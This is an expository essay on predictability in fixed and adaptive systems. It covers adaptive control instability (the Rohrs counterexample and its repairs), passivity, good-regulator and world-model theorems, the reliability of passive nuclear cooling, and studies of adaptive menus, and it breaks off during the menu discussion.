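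The motor is only an illustration, but the equation comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), who used it to test adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. A fixed linear controller passes the test easily. Rohrs and colleagues point out that disturbances don't affect whether such a loop is stable. Doubling the command also doubles the output, so a test at one command size predicts the behaviour at every size, at least until the power supply reaches its voltage limit.

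### Passive machines and unknown objects

The limit of 17 volts depends on a full description of the motor. A robot arm that handles whatever comes along a conveyor has no such description, because every object it grips becomes part of the control loop. A robot that moves smoothly in free air can still chatter against a hard surface.

Passivity, in the control engineer's sense, gets round this by counting energy. The power flowing into a machine through a point of contact is the force on it multiplied by its velocity there. With E for the energy stored in the machine, the definition of passivity becomes

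E(t) ≤ E(0) + ∫ F v dt

An ideal spring satisfies this with an equals sign, and friction makes the left side smaller.

When two passive machines touch, the energy that leaves one enters the other. Adding their inequalities therefore cancels the two integrals:

E₁(t) + E₂(t) ≤ E₁(0) + E₂(0)

If nothing outside adds energy, two passive machines in contact can never hold more energy than they began with, so an oscillation between them can't keep growing. If somebody pushes on the pair, it gains at most the energy of the push. The pair is therefore a passive machine too, and can safely touch a third passive machine. The argument doesn't depend on the machines' masses, shapes or stiffnesses.

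In 1988 the engineers Edward Colgate and Neville Hogan proved that a robot with a linear controller stays stable against every passive object only if the robot is itself passive at the point of contact. Otherwise, some combination of masses and springs will make it oscillate.

A machine can meet this condition even if it runs on mains power and has many sensors. For example, a computer can measure how far someone has pushed a robot's hand and drive the motors to push back with 100 newtons per metre, so that the hand feels like a spring. Pushing the hand in by 10 centimetres takes half a joule, and the hand returns half a joule on the way out, however much electricity the motors use.

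The guarantee is easy to lose, though. If the program raises the stiffness to 300 newtons per metre while the hand is pushed in, the hand gives back 1.5 joules, and the extra joule comes from the mains. So a robot that adapts its stiffness needs some way to track the energy it takes in and gives back. Even with a constant stiffness K, the hand gives back more energy than it took in if the computer updates the force only every T seconds. The force is slightly out of date, so it is too weak while the person pushes in and too strong on the way out. Friction has to absorb the difference, which requires at least KT/2 newtons for each metre per second of speed. For a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a thousand updates a second, that is 0.5 newtons for each metre per second.

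Colgate and Michael Peshkin, at Northwestern University, applied the idea in the mid-1990s to machines that people could work beside, which they called cobots, short for collaborative robots. The first cobots had computers, sensors and motors, but the motors only steered the wheels, and the worker supplied the push. A cobot could guide a heavy car part along a path defined in software, but it could not start moving by itself. Many later machines sold as cobots drive their own arms and rely instead on force and speed limits for safety.

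What passivity guarantees is a limit. It doesn't tell us the path of a cobot, which depends on the worker's push and on the program. The limit also covers energy and not harm. A 100-kilogram part moving at one metre per second carries 50 joules, enough to injure a trapped hand, and a boulder at the top of a hill is perfectly passive. (Nuclear engineers mean something else by the word when they speak of passive cooling, which works without pumps.)

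### Controllers that adjust themselves

A designer who doesn't know the motor's constants can't calculate good settings in advance. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model, which describes how an ideal machine would respond, and the controller adjusts its own parameters until the real machine matches it. Rohrs and colleagues used a reference model that approaches each commanded speed about three times as fast as the simple motor does.

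The controller sets the voltage to u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the command. For the simple motor, the perfect settings are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The controller looks for them with two rules:

dk_y/dt = y e

dk_r/dt = r e

Here e is the reference model's output minus the real output. The rules resemble the MIT rule of 1958, which was a reasonable guess. But around 1980 several groups proved that rules like these make the error go to zero, whatever the motor's constants are.

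Those proofs join two passive systems together. Let w stand for y or r, and let q be the running total of w × e. The adjustment rule takes in e and contributes w × q to the voltage. If we treat the product of what goes in and what comes out as power, then

e × w × q = q × dq/dt = rate of change of q²/2

The energy supplied to the rule is therefore q²/2, which is never negative, so the part of the machine that changes its own behaviour is passive in the control engineer's sense. The proof also requires the rest of the loop to be passive, so its output must never lag its input by more than a quarter of a cycle.

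This makes results much easier to predict, because one controller now suits a whole range of motors. But the extra lag breaks the condition on the rest of the loop. Rohrs and colleagues object that models of physical systems are very inaccurate about timing at high frequencies, so no designer can know that the condition holds.

### The counterexample

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on any of the adaptive algorithms they examined. The paper's simulations contained errors, which they corrected in their 1983 report without changing the conclusion. They started the controller at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, then let it adapt. Had these settings stayed frozen, the loop would have been stable by a factor of 26 and delivered 99 per cent of a steady command.

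| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Output and parameters grew steadily, then the system became unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | The output seemed to settle while k_y drifted, then the system became unstable |
| 0 | 3 | The output settled for a long time while k_y drifted, then the system became unstable |

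At a frequency of 16.1, the motor lags by half a cycle. The output and the error then contain waves of the same frequency, and the product of two such waves generally has a non-zero average, so the parameters climb. The adjustment path increasingly amplifies the error, and the half-cycle lag makes each correction push in the wrong direction. In the run with the varying command, the system became unstable while its parameters were still well inside the range that would have been safe if they had been fixed.

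The constant disturbance shows a slower failure. With a command of zero, the ideal output is zero, so e is simply −y, where y is the measured speed. The rule for k_y becomes

dk_y/dt = −y²

A square is never negative, so the rule can only strengthen the feedback. A loop gain of L leaves a fraction 1/(1 + L) of the disturbance in the output, and the rule keeps raising L as long as any of the disturbance remains. If the motor settles much faster than k_y changes, the measured speed is 3/(1 + L), where L is twice the size of k_y. It then takes about 800 seconds, or thirteen minutes, for k_y to drift from −0.65 to the limit of −17. An operator would see the error shrink steadily from 1.3 to 0.09 over that time, before the output began to oscillate.

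A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. They found the drift "most disconcerting" because a designer can restrict the commands but not the disturbances.

Engineers can work out whether a fixed linear loop is stable before they switch it on, but they can't do the same for this adaptive loop, because its stability depends on what happens to it afterwards.

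### Anderson's diagnosis

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, defends practitioners who distrust adaptive control. The review covers several methods whose defects were not obvious at first and usually appeared as unexpected instability. One is the MIT rule, which fails unpredictably, partly because it multiplies the error by the error's sensitivity to the parameter, and both grow with the command. Doubling the command therefore makes the parameter change about four times as fast, so an adaptation gain that was safe in a test with small commands may be too high in service.

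Anderson also argues that a model of a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. For example, the simple motor model, without the extra lag, is accurate when k_y is near −1 and would pass any test an engineer ran there, but it wrongly implies that the loop is stable at −20. An adaptive controller can learn from data gathered at one setting and then move to another where what it learned no longer holds.

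Anderson also describes bursting, in which an adaptive system behaves well for a long time, breaks into violent oscillation, and may then calm down again. With a constant command, the motor's steady speed is exactly right whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The pair 1.5 and −1 satisfies this, and so does the pair 20.5 and −20, which is unstable. While the command stays constant, the two pairs can't be distinguished from the measurements, and a little noise can push the parameters along the line from one towards the other while the output continues to look perfect. Once the loop oscillates, the measurements become informative again. In some systems this brings the parameters back to good values, and the drift can then begin again.

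Anderson describes the Rohrs counterexample as an attempt "to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". That description seems fair, and the attempt failed because engineers found repairs. But the counterexample did show that a proof of stability for a simplified plant is weak evidence that the real plant will be stable.

### Repairs and what they guarantee

One possible remedy for bursting is persistent excitation, which means keeping the command varied enough for the measurements to determine the parameters. In the ideal case this makes the parameters converge to their correct values, and it gives some protection against small disturbances. The drawback is that someone has to keep disturbing the machine. The variation must also be slow enough for the simple model to hold, since the command at 16.1 radians per second was varied and still made the loop unstable.

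Another remedy adds a term that pulls each parameter back towards zero. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, applies a version of this to the Rohrs plant, after recalling that unstable adaptive control contributed to the crash of a NASA X-15 rocket plane. The new rule is

dk_y/dt = γ (y e − ν y² k_y)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment and ν sets the strength of the pull. When the adjustment is very fast, Nguyen shows that the voltage approaches 2/ν times the gap between the ideal output and the real one.

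That is ordinary fixed feedback with a loop gain of 4/ν, so in this limit the repair makes the adaptive controller safe by turning it back into a fixed one. Nguyen's preferred value of ν for this plant, 0.426, gives a loop gain of 9.4, and the motor settles at 90 per cent of the ideal speed, much as it did with the 4.5-volt controller. Nguyen finds that ν must exceed 0.117, which is equivalent to keeping 2/ν below 17 volts.

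Nguyen says that robust methods give up exact tracking to keep errors bounded. In a second example, with an unstable plant and a target of 1, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised the standard adaptive controller. Nguyen's version tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds but settled at 1.5. Doubling the command exactly doubled its output, to 3. Two older repairs settled closer to the target, at 1.28 and 1.00, but doubling the command took them to 2.18 and 1.97, so a test at one command size did not predict the result at the other.

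Projection, the third remedy, limits how far a controller's parameters can move. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses it in adaptive flight controllers intended to pass certification, which requires guaranteed performance despite delays and errors in the model. Each parameter moves freely inside a preset region. Beyond the edge of that region, the rule progressively slows any further outward movement, stopping it at a second boundary a little further out. With an inner boundary of 10 and an outer one of 11, a parameter at 10.5 moves outwards at about half its normal speed, and it never passes 11.

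The proof that the parameter stays inside doesn't depend on the error, the plant or the disturbance, so the fence works like the goat's tether. But a bounded parameter is not yet a stable machine, as the first Rohrs run showed. Matsutani and colleagues prove that every signal stays bounded, from any starting state, under further conditions:

- The controller can measure the plant's whole state, not just its output.
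- The designer knows whether a positive input pushes the plant up or down.
- The ideal parameters lie inside the fence.
- The hidden dynamics are weak or fast enough, and a wider fence leaves less room for them.

The Rohrs plant doesn't meet the first condition, because its controller measures only the speed. For delays, Matsutani and colleagues concede that their condition essentially requires a plant that is already stable without control. When these conditions hold, the theorem lets an engineer predict limits again. But the engineer still can't predict where within those limits the parameters will be next winter without knowing what the machine will go through before then.

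### Jobs that a fixed machine cannot do

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety in the 1950s. It helps explain why people use adaptive machines despite their drawbacks. Suppose that, for any single response by a regulator, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A regulator with R responses facing D disturbances must then allow at least D/R different outcomes.

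Suppose the outdoor temperature for the house that loses 200 watts per degree can take the eleven whole-number values from 0 to 10 °C. A heater with one setting produces eleven room temperatures. A heater with three settings must produce at least 11/3, which means at least four room temperatures. Settings of 4,000, 3,200 and 2,400 watts achieve this minimum by keeping the room at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C. Holding the room at exactly 20 °C takes eleven settings.

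Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a regulator has, not the number of rules it follows. A thermostat has enough responses even though it always follows the same rule. Ashby's argument therefore shows that a plain heater cannot regulate temperature, but it does not show that a regulator has to adapt.

A different argument shows that some jobs need more than a fixed reaction to the current measurement. Suppose that a deviation x grows by itself, and that an input u either opposes it or reinforces it, depending on how someone wired the machine:

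dx/dt = x + b u, where b is either 1 or −1

When x = 1, the deviation shrinks only if 1 + bu is negative. If b is 1, u must be below −1, and if b is −1, u must be above 1, so no single value of u works in both cases. A controller can succeed by trying one direction and reversing if the deviation grows. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved that an adaptive rule can stabilise systems of this kind even if b is not specified in advance. Matsutani and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the designer knows the sign of b.

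Such a controller needs memory. Whether it also changes its rule depends, once again, on the description.

### Good regulators and models

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a paper whose theorem is much weaker than its title. The theorem does not show that a controller must contain a model of the world to succeed, although many writers have read it that way.

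According to a table in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), Conant and Ashby considered regulators that keep the outcome as constant as possible, measured by its entropy, and are no more complicated than necessary. They proved that such a regulator gives one definite response to each state of the system, and they called this function from states to responses a model.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) remarks that it takes some imagination to get the popular lesson from the good regulator theorem, since the function could be trivial. If the weather never changed, a 3,000-watt heater would be a perfect regulator, and its "model" of the house would be the single number 3,000. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, is also odd, because a room that is always at 35 °C has the lowest entropy possible. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo,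 Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models, not that all are.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model it guarantees can be trivial. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they show that an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates from sensory input. This is close to Dennett's view, and it tells us little about what is inside the machine. Having a model also doesn't imply having a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts the popular reading of Conant and Ashby, but points out that nobody concludes a thermostat is conscious because it contains a model of the room's temperature.

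In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a sharper result, the internal model principle. To cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For a constant disturbance, the simplest case, the copy is a running total of past errors. The 4.5-volt controller always falls 10 per cent short, but a controller that applies this total removes the shortfall completely. Once the error is zero, the total stays constant, just as the disturbance does. A controller can therefore satisfy the principle without containing anything we would call a picture of the world.

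Recent theorems show that AI agents capable of far more than steady regulation must have a far richer model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and achieves them almost as reliably as possible. It proves that anyone can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each result.

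The method resembles offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot's attempt to free a jammed part works 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter gives the robot a choice of goals, and its first move shows which it has chosen. One goal is to have at most k successes in ten attempts, and the other is to have more than k. A competent robot goes for "more than k" when k is 6, since that has a 65 per cent chance, and for "at most k" when k is 7, which has a 62 per cent chance. The switch reveals that the success rate is close to 0.7. In general, if P is the true probability and the agent's success rate is within a fraction δ of the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

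√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a flawless agent and an even chance, this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random simulated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe their whole environment.

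The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, such as thermostats. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent need not encode anything about how the world responds, even if it performs its task perfectly. For the agents it does cover, they caution that the theorem shows the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A model extracted from an agent predicts how the world will respond to an action, but not which goal someone will give the agent next.

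Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem is about changes in an agent's surroundings rather than its goal, such as a doctor's move to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. An agent that chooses well after any of a large set of such changes must have learned roughly what causes what. They call this a more precise good regulator theorem, but it covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis. A controller's decisions always affect its surroundings, so the proof doesn't yet apply to controllers, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them.

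Neither theorem requires an agent to change its rule while it is in use. A policy fixed before use can contain an accurate model and serve many goals, provided that the world still works as it did during training, which Richens and colleagues assume. Where nobody can learn an adequate model beforehand, they expect that an agent will have to learn partly during use, no faster than it can act and observe the results.

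## Reliability analysis of passive safety systems

A fixed design works only while conditions stay within the range its designers planned for, and emergency cooling in a nuclear reactor has to work in conditions that nobody can fully test in advance. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and can melt if nothing carries the heat away. Most existing plants remove this heat with pumps, which need electricity. Many newer designs rely more on passive cooling, in which water circulates because hot water is less dense than cold. Regulators want evidence that such a system will work, so nuclear engineers have had to define "passive" and estimate how often passive systems fail.

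### Four categories of passivity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, brought specialists together to agree on the vocabulary. IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a passive component as one that needs no external input to operate, whether power, a signal or a force. Energy stored inside the system is allowed. The document then sorts passive systems into four categories:

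| Category | Moving fluid? | Moving parts? | Outside signal? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | The metal tubes that enclose the fuel |
| B | Yes | No | No | Water circulating by itself through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | Sometimes | Yes | No | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Usually | Usually | Yes, to start | A raised tank that drains into the reactor once a battery-powered valve opens |

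Category D is a compromise between active and passive. The energy to start the system must come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas, the valves that start it may move only once, and human operators must not take part in starting it. Once started, the system must run by itself.

An early draft defined "passive" as having no moving parts, with a list of exceptions. The specialists agreed that a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a certain pressure, should count as passive although it moves. Some resisted including check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, because they doubted they were reliable enough. The group eventually chose "no external inputs" because it describes how a component works without prejudging how well it works. The IAEA warns that passivity is "not synonymous with reliability or availability", and adds that active designs with variable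 controls can perform a safety function much more precisely.

This definition also allows for goals in the weak sense. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and closes when it falls, so it limits the pressure much as a float valve limits the water level in a cistern.

### How a cooling loop can fail with nothing broken

Suppose a loop of water has a heater at the bottom and a cooler ten metres above it. The water is at 100 °C in the rising pipe and 60 °C in the falling one, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A cubic metre of the hotter water weighs about 25 kilograms less than a cubic metre of the cooler water, so over ten metres the cooler column exerts roughly 2,400 pascals more pressure at the bottom. This is about the pressure under 25 centimetres of water. A modest pump can supply a hundred times as much.

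When the flow is steady, friction uses up this push. Friction grows roughly with the square of the flow. The push grows with the temperature difference, which is proportional to the heat supplied divided by the flow. Setting the two equal gives

flow³ ∝ heat / resistance

If debris or a half-closed valve doubles the resistance, a flow of 12 kilograms per second falls to about 9.5. With a constant driving pressure, it would fall to 8.5. The loop makes up part of the loss because slower water picks up more heat on each pass and becomes less dense. This works rather like feedback, although nothing measures the flow. But if 9.5 isn't enough, nobody can increase the flow as they could with a pump.

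A passive safety system can fail to do its job even when no mechanical or electrical part has failed, because the natural forces it relies on are too weak under the conditions at the time. *Considerations on the performance and reliability of passive safety systems for nuclear reactors* (2016), from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, calls this a functional failure.

Many small things can cause a passive system to fail. WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), from the association of Western European nuclear regulators, points out that gases such as hydrogen, which don't condense in a heat exchanger as steam does, can build up there and block the flow. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024) lists the slope of a nominally horizontal pipe as something that matters in a passive loop but not in a pumped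 one.

Check valves show why weak forces are a problem. Many reactors have accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor when its own pressure drops. If an accumulator's check valve sticks, the pressure difference across it keeps growing as the reactor loses pressure, which generally forces the valve open. In some condenser loops, only the pressure from a few metres of water pushes on the valve. NEA notes that this pressure may never increase, so a stuck valve can stay shut and permanently disable the cooling.

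Other equipment can also disable a passive system, even when that equipment is working normally. In one of NEA's examples, a passive condenser draws steam from a steam generator, but an ordinary feedwater system keeps running and fills the generator with water, so the steam can no longer reach the condenser. Experiments have also shown that two natural-circulation loops can become unstable when connected, even if each runs steadily alone. The energy theorem for passive machines in contact doesn't rule out this instability, because the fuel keeps adding heat.

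Engineers usually protect against failures by installing several copies of a system. This helps much less against functional failure because one phenomenon can stop every copy at once, as IRSN points out.

### Counting failures in simulations

If a switch fails three times in 1,000 presses, engineers can estimate that it is 99.7 per cent reliable. Plant operators have gathered similar records for pumps and valves over decades, but they have very little experience of passive cooling systems in real accidents. Analysts therefore count failures in simulated accidents.

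The best-established procedure is Reliability Methods for Passive Systems (RMPS), a European project's extension of a method that Italian researchers began developing in the late 1990s. Galushin, Trundle and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Choose an accident, and define what would count as failure, such as a flow below the amount needed.
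2. Build a computer model of the system and check it against experiments where possible.
3. List the uncertain quantities, such as friction in the pipes or the temperature of the pool, and give each a range of values with probabilities. Experts supply these where data are lacking.
4. Vary the quantities to find out which of them matter most.
5. Draw a random value for each important quantity, simulate the accident, and repeat this many times.
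6. Count the share of runs that end in failure, and enter it in the plant's overall risk model beside the failures of valves and pumps.

Suppose that a loop needs a flow of 10 kilograms per second and that the simulations predict 12 on average, with the individual results scattered around 12 in a bell curve. The chance of falling short is

P(failure) = Φ((10 − 12)/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the scatter, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. If σ is 0.5, the requirement is four standard deviations below the prediction, and the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000. If σ is 1.0, it is only two standard deviations below, and the chance is about 2 in 100. Doubling the uncertainty has made failure about 700 times more likely, even though the predicted flow is still 12.

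Other small changes have equally large effects:

| Assumption | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|
| Average 12, standard deviation 0.5 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Average 12, standard deviation 1.0 | 2 in 100 |
| Average 11, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 in 100 |
| As in the first row, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance that gas blocks the loop | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, a rare event that the analyst might easily have left out contributes more than thirty times as much as everything in the original calculation. The analyst wouldn't discover it by using more precise values for friction or pool temperature.

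Estimating a small probability of failure also takes many runs. At 3 failures in 100,000, an analyst would expect to wait more than 30,000 runs for the first one. Analysts therefore commonly do far fewer, fit a curve to the results and read the probability of failure from its tail. Tyrväinen, Immonen and Helminen (2026), in *Reliability Estimation Method for SMR Passive Safety Systems*, consider it highly questionable whether anyone can estimate the tail properly this way. They also object that varying the inputs doesn't test whether the model itself is right.

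The meaning of a result like "2 in 100" depends on where the scatter comes from. NEA treats reliability as a property of the system and uncertainty as a property of the calculation. If the flow varies because the pool is warmer on some days than others, the loop will fall short on about 2 occasions in 100. But if the scatter comes from not knowing the friction in the pipes, the real friction still has one value, so the loop either works every time or fails every time. The 2 in 100 is then the chance that the designers have built a loop that always fails.

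This matters a great deal when a plant has three identical loops and needs only one. Suppose each loop has a 2 in 100 chance of failing. All three fail about once in 125,000 occasions if the failures are independent, but 2 times in 100 if they all result from the same misjudged friction.

### The BWRX-300 isolation condenser

Galushin and colleagues applied the method to the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor designed by GE Hitachi. Its emergency cooling uses isolation condensers, which one of the Fukushima reactors also had. Steam from the reactor rises into heat exchangers in a pool above it, condenses, and runs back down by gravity. The reactor has three of these loops, and one is enough to cool it. A loop starts when either of its two return valves opens, so the system falls in the IAEA's category D.

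The researchers simulated a shutdown from full power 93 times. The highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel averaged 569.40 kelvins, or about 296 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees. No run came near the limit of 1,204 °C, which is about 18,000 standard deviations above the average. A direct estimate and six versions of a statistical model all gave a failure probability of zero.

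Galushin and colleagues nevertheless thought a probability of zero was inappropriate, because natural circulation is complicated and they had varied only a limited set of quantities. They chose one in ten million by judgement. They justified this figure by noting that it was about as low as the probability of the least likely event in their risk model, an internal rupture in a solenoid valve, and close to what another team had calculated for a different reactor. These comparisons make the figure look reasonable but don't provide evidence about this condenser.

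The 93 runs without a failure rule out only a failure probability above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The size of the margin is more reassuring, since no plausible error in the friction would make the tubes 900 degrees hotter. This is good evidence for the simulated conditions, but the study left out gases that don't condense, the stability of the flow, and the effects of running several loops together, which are among the most likely causes of functional failure.

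The calculated probability that the whole system would be unavailable was about 2.5 in 10 million. Over 80 per cent of this came from false signals that shut the isolation valves, often while another loop was out of service for maintenance, and about 16 per cent from a shared failure of all the heat exchangers. Most of the calculated risk in this passive system therefore comes from the equipment that can switch it off, and natural circulation contributes almost nothing. For a larger reactor, the ESBWR, the figure is about 2 in 1,000, mainly because that design needs two of its four loops and its analysts assumed that loops would spend more time under maintenance.

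When the researchers made failure of natural circulation 100 times more likely as a check, the expected frequency of core damage rose by only 0.6 per cent. But this result depends on their assumption that circulation fails independently in each of the three loops, which makes it almost impossible for all three to fail that way together. If a single cause could stop circulation in all three, and had a probability of one in ten million, the system's unavailability would rise by about 40 per cent. At 100 times that probability, unavailability would be about 40 times its original value.

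Tyrväinen and colleagues arrived at the same number by another route. They studied a small Finnish reactor for district heating, whose inner vessel sits inside a second one in a pool of water. Instead of simulating thousands of accidents, they asked experts to place each accident on a scale:

| Experts' assessment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The cooling cannot fail | 1 in 10 million |
| It should not fail, but there is some uncertainty | 1 in 10,000 |
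| It could fail, but this is unlikely | 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 |
| It is assumed to fail | 1 |

An ordinary shutdown got the lowest value, and a leak at the bottom of the outer vessel got 1 in 100. The value for "cannot fail" covers failures that nobody has identified, and Tyrväinen and colleagues note that earlier work used it for the emergency cooling of NuScale, an American reactor. It seems to have become the conventional value when analysts know of no way for a failure to happen. The convention helps them finish a risk calculation, but no set of tests supports it. The advantage of the Finnish method is that it makes the judgement obvious, whereas a simulation with thousands of runs can hide the judgements used to set its input ranges.

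### What stands behind the simulations

A simulation's reliability depends on the experiments that its designers used to check it. Galushin and colleagues report good agreement between their model and reference results from TRACG, which is itself a simulation program. WENRA warns that passive cooling can operate outside the range in which experiments have validated such programs. A passive system may also work only in a narrow range of conditions, so regulators want proof that it will stay a safe distance from any "cliff edge", a point at which a small change in conditions turns success into failure.

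NEA reports that, as of June 2020, some passive systems had been tested in large-scale and even full-scale experiments, and computer programs could predict the behaviour of a single cooling loop with small errors. The errors can grow considerably once the loop is part of a complete plant. Most whole-plant tests use reduced-scale models, and it is hard to know how well gravity-driven flow in a small model represents flow in a real reactor.

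Operating experience with passive systems accumulates slowly because active systems often handle minor upsets first, so the passive ones seldom run. Testing is also difficult, since some valves are opened by a small explosive charge and a test destroys them. WENRA adds that people can still impair a passive system without touching its controls, for example by leaving a tool in it during construction.

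The NEA report supports passive systems but maintains that each design needs its own demonstration. Designers have provided these, and regulators in some countries have checked the results independently and licensed the reactors. Still, the NEA found no accepted guideline for identifying how a passive system might fail. Its report also describes how the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, analysed a system that lowers the reactor's pressure and removes heat through an exchanger in a pool. For one accident, the CEA put the chance that the physical process would fail at more than 10 per cent, although analysts tend to expect the process to fail much less often than the valves.

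That figure and the one in ten million for the BWRX-300 differ by a factor of a million, though both systems count as passive. We can therefore infer very little about a system's reliability from the fact that it is called passive. The calculations seem most useful for comparing two versions of one design, such as a loop with wider pipes or a higher pool, because many errors in the model affect both versions similarly. The smallest figures are much less trustworthy as absolute probabilities.

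According to NEA (2026), a workshop of about 150 specialists in Paris in spring 2026 found that consensus was still evolving on how to model passive systems and how to judge the results, and that the high cost of large experiments limited the data. Participants also observed that plants with passive systems still need people, but their work shifts towards monitoring, diagnosis, verification and recovery.

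### The double pendulum

Uncertainty about cooling loops comes largely from incomplete knowledge of gases, friction and the rest of the plant. A double pendulum is passive in every sense that a hammer is, but it can be unpredictable even when we know its laws completely. Newton's laws determine its whole motion from the lengths and masses of its two rods and their starting angles and speeds.

If someone gives it a small push, it swings regularly and we can predict its path well. If someone lifts it high and lets go, the motion is usually chaotic, which means that small errors grow by a constant factor in each interval of time. Until the error becomes large, we can write

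error after t seconds = starting error × 10^(t/T)

where T is the time in which the error grows tenfold. Half a second is a plausible value for rods about as long as a school ruler. An error of a thousandth of a degree in the starting angle then grows to 100 degrees in two and a half seconds, by which time the forecast is useless. Measuring the angle a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only a second and a half.

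The pendulum's final position and the limits of its motion are much easier to predict. Friction eventually brings it to rest, hanging straight down. If it starts from rest, its centre of gravity never rises above its starting height, because nothing supplies the energy to lift it higher.

Reactor analysts also aim for predictions of this kind. The water in a cooling loop is turbulent, and nobody can forecast the path of a single drop, but analysts need to know only whether enough water gets through and whether the fuel stays below its temperature limit. When the path itself matters, a machine with sensors and power can be more predictable than a passive one. Control laboratories routinely use a motor and a fixed feedback rule to balance a double pendulum upright, and anyone can then predict where its tip will be a minute later, as long as the power stays on.

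## Laboratory experiments with fixed and adaptive interfaces

Most people predict what a machine will do from what it did last time, rather than from equations, as an engineer can with a motor. Someone who opens the same menu every day hardly reads it because she already knows where "Print" is. Software that rearranges the menu to save her time may make that knowledge useless.

Since the 1980s, researchers have run experiments in which people use fixed and changing versions of the same tool. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) sets out the usual terms. A static interface doesn't change in use. An adaptive interface changes under the system's control, as when a phone reorders its apps according to use. An adaptable interface changes only when the user changes it, as when a phone's owner drags the icons around.

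"Passive" here means only that the layout stays the same in use. "Adaptive" has a looser meaning than in control engineering, because many of the programs in these experiments change what the user finds in a given place by following a fixed rule, such as "show the eight commands used most recently".

### Menus that reorder themselves

In *Dynamic versus static menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) gave 63 people 24 tasks in a menu-driven program. The menu items stayed in a fixed order for 12 of the tasks, while for the other 12 the program kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. On the first set of tasks, people using the moving menus were significantly slower than people using the fixed ones. On the second set, the type of menu made no difference. Most people (81 per cent) preferred the fixed menus.

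Later summaries tend to leave out the second set. For example, *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus* (Findlater, 2004) reports only that the fixed menus were faster. According to *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006), the fixed menus also listed their items alphabetically, which helps people who are new to a menu. The moving menus therefore lacked both stability and alphabetical order, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

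Greenberg and Witten had found the opposite in 1985 with a telephone directory. Their adaptive version shortened the path through the menus to the names people looked up most often, and it was faster than the fixed version. Gajos and colleagues suggest that rearranging the directory caused little disruption because it had over a thousand entries, too many for people to remember where each one was.

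### Changes by the system or by the user

A split menu puts a few popular items at the top, above a dividing line. *Split menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994) reports two field studies in which this design cut the time people took by 17 or 58 per cent, depending on the site and the menus. The menus kept the same layout during use.

Findlater and McGrenere compared three ways of choosing the top four items in a menu. In the static menu, these were the four items the participant would need most often, which the researchers knew because they had the whole task sequence in advance. The adaptive menu reserved two places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. The adaptable menu started with nothing at the top, and participants could move items there by clicking arrows.

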